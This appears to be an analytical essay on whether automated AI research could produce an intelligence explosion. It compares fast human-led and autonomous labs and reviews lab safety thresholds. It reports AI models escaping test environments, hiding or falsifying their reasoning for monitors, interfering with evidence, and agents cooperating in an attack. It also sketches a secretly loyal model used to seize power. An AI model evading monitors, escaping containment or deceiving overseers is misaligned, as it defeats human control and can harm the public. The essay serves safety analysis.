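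AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Otherwise, an explosion from software alone looks implausible, because it would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case people could have set one off without any AI help. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this, so I wouldn't treat the need for experiments as a fixed limit. It is still probably the best reason to doubt the 17-month case.

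### Training runs and the time between rounds

In the worked case, the last three doublings together take about two months, so software would improve more than eightfold before a single three-month training run had finished. A laboratory could partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model with further training and better tools. More efficient training also shortens the run needed to reach a given ability, but nobody knows how much time either method could save.

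*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how this delay affects the calculation. If the worked case continued, its ever-shorter doublings would add up to about 19 months, at which point software would be infinitely good. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time, meaning the time for one round of improvement, also shrinks towards zero fast enough. Any lower limit on the generation time, even three seconds, would rule it out.

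This rules out infinite progress, but progress could still be dangerous. Suppose every round takes three months, and four successive rounds improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year the software is 1,024 times better, although no round has become any shorter. Ord thinks growth is more likely to speed up as AI shortens each round, then settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate once the rounds can't get shorter, and finally level off. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year, could be dangerously fast.

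Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both versions. Both values are about 1.39 in the worked case, but only because β is close to 1 there.

### Too many researchers to use at once

In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are 2,000 or 200 million to start with. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find a change, make it, test it and then build on the result.

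AI research has the same difficulty. Some computations must wait for earlier ones to finish, however many chips are available, and researchers have to divide the work without duplicating it and then combine what they find. AI systems could be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they write. But copies of one model also tend to have the same biases, so adding another copy to a million may contribute little.

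In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and combining work improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve even more slowly than that, automation could raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks an explosion will probably happen anyway. Hardly anyone has measured the limits on dividing and combining work, and he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem to see when additional agents stop helping.

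### Acceleration while people still work

None of this shows that acceleration begins at full automation. Cunningham and colleagues study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to make progress in AI capabilities speed up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their definition holds human labour fixed, but not necessarily at zero, so a laboratory with 1,000 researchers could meet the condition while all of them were still working.

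Full automation is therefore unnecessary for self-sustaining acceleration. It is also insufficient, since a fully automated laboratory with r below 1 would slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that the next doubling takes about twice as much research effort. To sustain progress without more human effort, a model that is 4.5 points better must therefore roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

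Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

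The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. It depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper lists a newer estimate of ten times. Using that figure and changing nothing else, I get a threshold of about 7%, which a 9% gain would already exceed. Research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. If staff were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. It seems the condition could be met soon, or might just have been met, but public data aren't enough to tell.

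Amdahl's law still applies to a laboratory whose progress has started to accelerate. If people permanently keep a tenth of the work at their old pace, and nothing can make up for it, progress will level off near ten times its old speed. For acceleration to continue, the human share must keep shrinking. Tadepalli calculates how fast it would have to shrink in a model where it never reaches zero. A lasting explosion in that model requires the human share to fall fast enough and AI to get cheaper to run fast enough to supply labour for the tasks it has taken over. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1.

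The return on cheaper AI is only just high enough, at 1.07. Each year, better software has made AI about 2.5 times cheaper to run, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The return on the shrinking human share is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This figure is based mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remained for people.

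Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the model also leaves out compute for experiments. Still, a loop could keep accelerating even if some people always remained in it, in which case how fast their share falls matters more than whether it reaches zero.

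I have more doubts about the human share than that high return suggests. METR used tasks that it could time and score. People may keep a different kind of work longest, such as deciding whether to abandon a research direction, and a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily make AI better at it. If this work shrinks more slowly than coding does, it will become the bottleneck sooner than the calculation implies.

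### The case against an explosion

A sceptic can accept that AI will do nearly all research tasks and still doubt that progress will keep accelerating. Feedback loops are common in technology. Better chips, for example, have long helped engineers design better chips, yet steady progress in computer hardware has required more and more researchers. The sceptic expects AI research to follow the same pattern once it has used up its easiest improvements.

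Past data may also overstate how much software contributed to progress. Algorithms improved while compute for training was growing four- or fivefold a year, so some of the gains credited to them may have come from the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it. In that case, progress would stall if the number of chips stopped growing, however clever the AI researchers were. One answer is that laboratories developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more chips, and might otherwise have found algorithms that didn't depend on more chips, but past data can't show whether such algorithms exist.

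Early acceleration could also be brief, because AI improves some parts of the process much more than others. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes almost twice as efficient, and further work on that step gains almost nothing. Amdahl's law applies here too, but the bottleneck is an algorithm that is hard to improve rather than slow people. Anyone measuring progress during this brief acceleration could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

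Data is another possible limit. AI can test its own code within minutes, but a new drug or material needs slow, expensive trials. AI could therefore become far better at coding, mathematics and improving its own algorithms while advancing slowly elsewhere. I find this a better argument for a narrow explosion than for no explosion. A narrow one would still be dangerous if it covered hacking, for example, where much of the work is also digital and quick to check.

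AI researchers have long been divided over whether to expect an intelligence explosion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of people who publish in the field, the median respondent didn't expect one but gave the idea substantial credence. Answers had changed little since 2016. The survey was conducted before agents did much of the work at leading laboratories, so it is weak evidence about the present.

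Together, these objections are a strong case against assuming that automation must lead to runaway growth, but a weaker case for expecting a manageable pace. Most of them are compatible with research becoming several times faster before a bottleneck limits further acceleration, and none shows that a bottleneck would reliably do this while the pace is still safe.

### When people actually slow the loop

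Whether autonomous research is the greater threat depends on how much of the delay comes from people. Suppose one cycle of research at a laboratory takes 30 days: 20 for experiments and training, seven for the agents' other work, and three waiting for people to decide. Removing the people would cut the cycle to 27 days, making research only 11% faster, so the runaway argument gives little reason to worry about autonomy at this laboratory.

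Now suppose that better software cuts the experiments and training to two days and the agents' other work to half a day. The human work still takes three days, but what was a minor delay is now more than half of a cycle of five and a half days. Removing people would make research 2.2 times as fast and let the next improvement speed up a larger share of the cycle. The laboratory therefore has much more to gain by removing them than it did before.

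People limit the speed of the loop only while their work is both necessary and slow. Their work is necessary if research would go badly without it, or if a rule stops the research until they have done it. Once AI can make a decision as well as people can, they will keep making it only if such a rule or the laboratory's own restraint requires it. Their work is slow if it takes up a substantial part of the cycle. AI help can shorten the work without taking any decision away from people. If it cut the three days to three hours, the cycle would be almost as fast as one with nobody in it.

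An assessor can check both conditions. Job logs can be used to measure how long finished work waits for a person. To test whether the person's work is necessary, the assessor can ask what the laboratory would lose if agents carried on without waiting, and whether anything prevents them from doing so. If three managers take three days to approve each large training run, they may well be slowing research. If they start approving runs within minutes, they no longer are, even though they still make the decision.

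## Comparing autonomous research with a fast human-led team

METR concluded in its November 2026 assessment that Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, while people at the company still set the research directions. This is the best evidence yet that a human-led team can speed up sharply. If a laboratory can double its pace without handing its main decisions to AI, someone who watches only for autonomy could miss much of the danger.

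### How METR measured the speed-up

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

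The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

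METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate.

That guess is hard to check because Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and several intermediate measures. Anthropic had also been cautious in public before METR's assessment came out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too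 high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

A similar acceleration has happened before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. At the time, companies were adopting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and putting more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's reference period starts around then, so if the two indexes are comparable, progress at Anthropic in 2026 was about 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 times as fast as frontier progress before April 2024. A good human idea can evidently speed up the field about as much as AI help has so far.

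### How much faster the researchers are working

AI is helping the researchers more than a doubling of progress suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that help from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute has grown no faster since. For the overall rate of progress to double from 1 to 2, the contribution from algorithms has to triple from 0.5 to 1.5. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour.

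Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve. Staff have probably overestimated such gains before, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on METR's. With an acceleration of 1.3, the same calculation gives only about two and a half times the labour before the adjustment for easy ideas.

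If the estimate of ten is roughly right, people at Anthropic are directing far more work than before, even though AI can't yet make major contributions to the core of model training on its own.

In May 2026, before it had measured this possibility, METR described it in an objection to Anthropic's February risk report. In METR's example, AI does all of a laboratory's engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, and progress could speed up massively even though people still control the overall direction. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could not detect such a case, because the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer employees could give was a probability below 50%, which covers both 1% and 49%.

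METR nevertheless agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from that model was very low. It was less comfortable by November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How speed alone endangers control

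Suppose a safety team spends a year working out how a certain kind of monitor fails. If AI progress continues at its old pace, the newest models will be one year's progress ahead of the ones the team studied by the time it publishes. If the pace doubles, they will be ahead by what used to be two years' progress. For its findings to be as useful as before, the team would have to finish in six months.

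Safety research could keep up with capabilities research if AI helped it as much and it had enough compute. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's safety research is keeping up.

Outside institutions are unlikely to speed up as much. During the eleven weeks METR's assessment took, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about 22 weeks at the earlier rate. At that pace, a parliament that takes two years to pass a law would see four years' worth of progress in that time. Outsiders can also find it hard to notice the change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped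 once and then returned to its usual rate, although that argument fails once internal models are included.

When research speeds up, a company also loses more ground to its rivals by being careful. At double speed, holding back a model for six weeks of extra testing sets the company back as much as a twelve-week delay used to. Managers may then approve tests that they would once have sent back. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear something like this. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several employees said their executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

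None of this requires AI to make the research decisions. Ordinary training run by people can also produce a misaligned system by accidentally rewarding cheating. Mills's sources describe unreleased models that are very hard to contain in internal tests, and that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so this is weaker evidence than the published evaluations, but it agrees with the trends AISI reported in December.

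The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists unsanctioned behaviour during testing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. People led the research behind these models. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of the work as late as February. An AI system can therefore develop an unintended habit, the first step in the inheritance argument, without autonomous research. Autonomy matters more for whether anyone catches the habit before it reaches a successor.

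### Fast automation without a self-directing agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI research could become almost fully automatic without any AI system directing it. Research consists of tasks, such as proposing a design, writing code, running a test and comparing results. A separate AI service could do each task, deliver the result and stop. If better services help build the next set, AI technology as a whole improves itself, as an industry does when its factories make better machine tools. No single system needs to rewrite itself or have goals that last beyond its task.

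People could choose the purpose of such a process and inspect its results, while the tasks in between ran at machine speed. Drexler saw self-directing agents as one product people could make with this process but didn't have to.

His argument supports the reply on speed. A software intelligence explosion could happen among obedient tools, and taking away an AI's goals would not slow it down. The argument also removes a common reason for thinking that uplift must stay slow, that only an independent artificial researcher could close the improvement loop.

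It gives less support to the idea that people would be safely in charge of such a process. Narrow services have little opportunity to plot sabotage, which makes it less likely. But a service that writes careless tests can still teach a successor to cheat, as in the example of the 2,000 programming exercises. Someone has to inspect what passes from one service to the next, but at high speed the services will produce far more than people can read.

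Laboratories have also departed from Drexler's proposal by building general-purpose agents that work for hours or days at a time and can hand work to one another. Broad skills and a way to communicate allowed about 700 of OpenAI's agents to cooperate in attacking Hugging Face. Drexler showed that research can be fast without autonomy, but the outcome depends on which systems companies choose to build, and general-purpose agents are currently easier to put to new uses than a large collection of narrow tools.

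### Control by too few people

Even if AI systems stay obedient, a few people could use the ones they control to take power over everyone else. This danger and loss of control need different safeguards, because an AI that follows every instruction is less likely to escape human control but more useful to someone trying to seize power.

Suppose the head of a laboratory wants the next model to be secretly loyal to him. He has it trained on data that teach this loyalty, and the model then prepares the data for its own successor. This is the chain from the inheritance argument, except that a person starts it. If 50 engineers see the data and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does the work and only three people see the data, that chance is 0.95³, or about 86%.

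Autonomous research therefore also makes it easier to seize power, because plotters no longer need help from people who would witness what they were doing. But a human-led team offers no protection if it is small enough, because a team is still human-led when three people who agree with each other make all its decisions.

Speed matters here because it can give a company a larger lead over its rivals. At the old pace of research, rivals can probably match or contain the advantage of a company that is six months ahead. If research runs ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. A government that relied on a rival company's models to resist a takeover might then find them useless.

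### The four cases

Comparing four imagined laboratories makes it easier to separate the effects of autonomy and speed. All four have the same hidden fault in their training process. Two work at the old pace and two work ten times as fast. In each pair, people lead the research at one laboratory and AI agents conduct it alone at the other.

A simple measure of the danger is how much progress each laboratory makes before people stop it:

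progress before the stop = acceleration × (weeks to notice + weeks to stop)

Suppose people notice the fault after four weeks when they lead the work, and after 20 weeks when they don't. In all four cases, they then need two weeks to agree on a halt and carry it out.

| Case | Detection | Ability to stop | Further acceleration | Progress before the stop, in weeks at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
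| Slow, human-led | Staff know the work and have time to question it | Staff can halt one part and continue the rest themselves | Limited by people's pace | 6 |
| Fast, human-led | Good only if review grows with output | Staff can halt the work, but each week's delay costs more | Continues if AI takes over more of the work | 60 |
| Slow, autonomous | Depends on monitors and occasional audits | People can cut the compute, but few could take over the work | Possible as soon as someone lifts the cap on pace | 22 |
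| Fast, autonomous | The same, with ten times as much to check | People may act only after several successors exist | Limited by compute, experiments and r | 220 |

The delays are invented, but the calculation would have the same structure with different ones. Autonomy lengthens the time before people act, and speed increases the progress made in that time, so the two effects multiply. The fast autonomous laboratory therefore makes more than four years' worth of progress before people stop it, although neither change alone produces much more than one year's worth.

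With these delays, the human-led team would stop after 6 weeks and the autonomous laboratory after 22, so at equal speed the laboratory would make about 3.7 times as much progress before stopping. The human-led team would be the greater danger only if AI sped it up by more than that. At METR's estimate of a twofold speedup, the team would make 12 weeks' worth of progress before stopping, compared with 22 for an autonomous laboratory working at the old pace. By this measure autonomy would be worse today, but a human-led team sped up fourfold would be worse than an autonomous laboratory at the old pace, because it would make 24 weeks' worth of progress.

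The four-week delay assumed for the human-led team may well be too short. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, even though people led nearly all of its research at the time. If a fast human-led team also needs 20 weeks to notice the fault, it makes 220 weeks' worth of progress, the same as the fast autonomous laboratory. Keeping people in charge is an advantage only to the extent that they notice problems and act on them sooner.

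Harm also depends on more than the progress made before the stop. During its 22 weeks, the slow autonomous laboratory could have used agents to write the data and tests for a successor without any person examining them. The human-led team's six weeks of work, directed by people who understand it, would probably leave less to repair, even if both laboratories had reached the same level of capability.

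### What each one adds

Even at the same speed as a human-led team, autonomous research removes the independent human reviewer and makes a halt harder to sustain. A laboratory whose staff no longer understand their own training process can switch off its agents, but it cannot continue without them and will be under pressure to switch them on again. If the agents are badly misaligned, they may also interfere with the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop, as some of OpenAI's agents did on a small scale.

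Another weakness of an autonomous laboratory held to a slow pace is that its managers could, in an afternoon, remove the compute limit or compulsory wait that slows it down. A slow human-led team would have to automate its research before it could go as fast as the unrestricted laboratory, and outsiders would have some chance of noticing.

If two research programs are equally autonomous, the faster one mainly leaves people less time to respond, and a flaw can pass through more successor models each year. People outside the laboratory also have less time, including those who defend hospitals against hacking, whether or not the model that helps the hackers is misaligned.

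If current training produces seriously misaligned models, slow autonomous research is therefore more worrying than a fast human-led team, provided the team's review still works. If the models are mostly obedient, the fast team is more worrying, because obedient AI can still give people dangerous abilities before anyone is ready. In either case, the fast autonomous laboratory is the worst of the four.

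### Stopping, refusing, reporting and negotiating

The best answer to the reply is that people can stop work, refuse an order, warn outsiders and make agreements with rivals, while an autonomous loop cannot be relied on to do these things. People at AI companies tried all four in 2026, with mixed results.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of possibly critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. On 1 September, about three weeks after the first reports of the delay, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers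 ahead of IPOs* (2026) adds that OpenAI at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. People delayed the model and then restricted it, but three weeks is very little time for new safety research.

Refusal has been less effective. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused one of its requests on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later. When another company supplies a similar model, a refusal may do little more than change which company does the work.

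One advantage of having people in the laboratory is that they can warn the public. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Agents can report problems too, but their developer decides what to train them to report and who receives the reports. Warnings only help if someone acts on them, and Anthropic has not stopped building more capable models.

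Negotiation could achieve the most, but it has produced the least so far. In a joint statement published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaders of the main AI companies said that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The leaders recognise the danger and can discuss it with each other, which nobody could expect competing autonomous loops to do. But the option to buy time does not yet exist.

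### Whether competition leaves people free to act

Suppose two companies are competing for a contract worth $1 billion. If both test their models fully, each has a 50% chance of winning. A company that cuts its testing while its rival doesn't raises its chance to 80%, but takes on a 5% risk of an accident that would cost it $2 billion. On average, cutting the tests gains it 30% of $1 billion, or $300 million, and costs it 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million.

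If the rival has already cut its tests, the calculation is the same, because cutting its own raises the company's chance of winning from 20% back to 50%. Both companies therefore cut their tests. Each ends up with its original 50% chance and an added expected loss of $100 million, and the public bears the risk of two accidents. Neither company is reckless or misinformed, and both would prefer an agreement to test fully if each could verify that the other was keeping it.

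Real companies have more freedom than this. They can lose customers and staff after an accident, and they differ in how much they care about harm to others. Still, they explain their behaviour in similar terms. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would only change who leads. In November a spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Fortune (2026) reports one researcher's explanation that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

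Both companies were also preparing to go public in 2026. Managers who have promised investors fast growth may find a long pause harder to justify, although they would also have to explain an accident. A single company appears able to delay for weeks, but no leading company has yet given up its position for a year.

A human-led team under this much pressure keeps some of its advantages over autonomous research. People who can't slow down on their own can still fix a particular fault, restrict who gets a model or tell a government what they have seen. But when research is moving too fast, the most important response is to stop for as long as the safety work needs, and competition prevents that even if the same people stay in charge.

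### Whether uplift lasts

Human-led research may only be a stage, though the four cases treat it as something a laboratory can keep. In Anthropic's account of its own history, people first wrote all the code, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Its agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The next stage on Anthropic's timeline is "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves. The timeline gives no date for this stage.

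Each stage of automation makes the next one easier, because the improvements that let a model help a researcher more also reduce the need for the researcher. The pressure to remove people also grows as they account for more of the delay. A laboratory can reach autonomous research through a series of sensible delegations.

Forecasts of when this might happen are rough. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would put superintelligence within a year.

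Todd extrapolates from only about six months of data. A person still approves the work that Claude "leads", so people could still be in charge of a laboratory even if the curve reached 100%. The last tasks, especially choosing which problems matter, could easily take much longer than the first ones. But recent forecasts have erred towards caution. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

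Uplift could last if people remained better than AI at something research needs, if they kept finding new work as AI took over the old, or if a law or agreement required it. The first two conditions depend on how the technology develops, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Without a law or agreement, a leading laboratory seems more likely than not to eventually let agents make most of its research decisions.

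A faster human-led team would also reach autonomous research sooner, which weakens the comparison between the two as alternatives. If a laboratory is four years away, at its current pace, from being able to do without its human researchers, doubling that pace cuts the time to two years. Its leaders would then have half as long to learn how to supervise autonomous research.

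## Choosing a limit on autonomy, on speed or on both

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A threshold for AI research could depend on autonomy alone, on speed alone, on either one, or on both together. These designs treat the four laboratories of the previous section differently:

| Threshold | Slow, human-led | Fast, human-led | Slow, autonomous | Fast, autonomous |
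|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Speed only | Doesn't apply | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Either one | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Both together | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |

Every design limits the fast autonomous laboratory but not the slow human-led one. The slow laboratory has the same hidden fault as the others, so the fault has to be found there through ordinary safety testing.

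### Dangers missed and harmless work stopped

An autonomy threshold doesn't restrict a human-led team that advances AI faster than its safety research can keep up. It can also block work that hardly anyone would object to. For example, a rule against any unsupervised step would have stopped Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models.

A speed threshold misses unchecked work at the slow autonomous laboratory and applies to teams that have simply had a good idea. For example, a threshold set a little below double would have applied to the companies that built the first reasoning models. Their work was not necessarily harmless, though, because fast progress leaves outsiders less time to prepare, no matter who causes it.

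A limit that applies when research crosses a threshold for either autonomy or speed misses the fewest dangers but burdens the most harmless work. Requiring both burdens the least harmless work but misses the most dangers. It is also easy to evade, since a laboratory could make autonomous research look human-led by having a person hastily sign off on each step.

Measurement errors widen this difference. Suppose a test for autonomy and a test for speed each wrongly flag 10% of harmless laboratories and miss 30% of dangerous ones, meaning those that are both fast and autonomous. If the errors are unrelated, a threshold that requires one positive test flags 19% of harmless laboratories and misses 9% of dangerous ones. Requiring two positive tests lowers the first figure to 1% but raises the second to 51%.

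The right design also depends on how fast human-led teams have become. Suppose a threshold is meant to allow at most 15 weeks' worth of progress between the appearance of a fault and a halt. With the invented delays of the previous section and an acceleration of 2, the fast human-led team makes 12 weeks' worth of progress in that time, the slow autonomous laboratory 22 and the fast autonomous one 44. An autonomy threshold then covers only the two laboratories that exceed 15 weeks. Once acceleration passes 2.5, the human-led team exceeds 15 weeks too, but the threshold does not cover it. A limit on autonomy that suits today's laboratories could therefore stop working as human-led teams get faster.

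This favours a threshold that either autonomy or speed can trigger. Its main drawback is cost, which whoever sets it can reduce by requiring different safeguards for autonomy and for speed.

### Google's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. Broadly, a model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable total cost.

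Unlike the acceleration level, which depends on what has happened, the automation level depends on what the model could do. Google could therefore reach the automation level while its staff still made every research decision. Agents could also run much of the company's research without Google reaching that level, if they could not do one team's work.

Google recommends a higher level of security for automation than for acceleration. The levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. For acceleration, Google recommends level 3, which may include measures that stop anyone from reaching the weights alone. For automation, it recommends level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection for data centres.

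The difference comes from what a thief would gain. Google expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into its workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to someone without those workflows. A group with plenty of chips and 50 good researchers could do the work of 150 people if it stole a model that triples a researcher's output. If it stole a model that replaces researchers, each copy would do one researcher's work, so the group's output would depend on how many copies its chips could run.

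Google's stated reason for level 4 is that such a group could quickly reach far stronger systems, which could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. This reason applies even if the stolen model is perfectly obedient, since it would obey whoever stole it. Misalignment is a smaller part of Google's reasoning. Google mentions that AI systems themselves might gain unrestricted access, and it has a separate, lower level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

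Neither research level requires Google to slow its research. When a model reaches one, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, supported by a safety case, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but it can continue development without that judgement. A fast human-led team would therefore have to guard its model more closely but could keep up its pace. An assessor should ask whether Google treats building a successor as high-risk internal use, since that determines whether the safety case comes before or after the model starts that work.

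### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Either autonomy or speed can trigger the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the autonomy route requires a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The speed route requires two years of progress at the baseline rate to happen in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring more acceleration if it continues. A doubling caused by a good human idea would not trigger the threshold. This exempts some harmless work, but it also lets a company dispute how much AI contributed.

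Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes at least four times as much research labour. If so, a threshold at doubled productivity would have applied much earlier.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic therefore met the threshold because of speed while people still led its research, and a limit on autonomy alone would not have applied.

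The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a lower level for uplift and a higher one for either autonomy or speed. A model reaches the lower level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of model to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's speed trigger is thus a fivefold acceleration, compared with Anthropic's twofold. The response is also more severe, because OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have revised these levels since.

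### What happened when a speed threshold came close

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed this threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra read METR's results in November and judged that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

People who had seen the same confidential evidence could reasonably disagree about whether speed had reached the threshold of 2. Anthropic's private figures implied 1.97, and the gap between that and 2 was much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. A speed threshold should therefore specify how certain the estimate has to be. It could apply when the central estimate reaches 2, or earlier, once 2 falls within the credible range.

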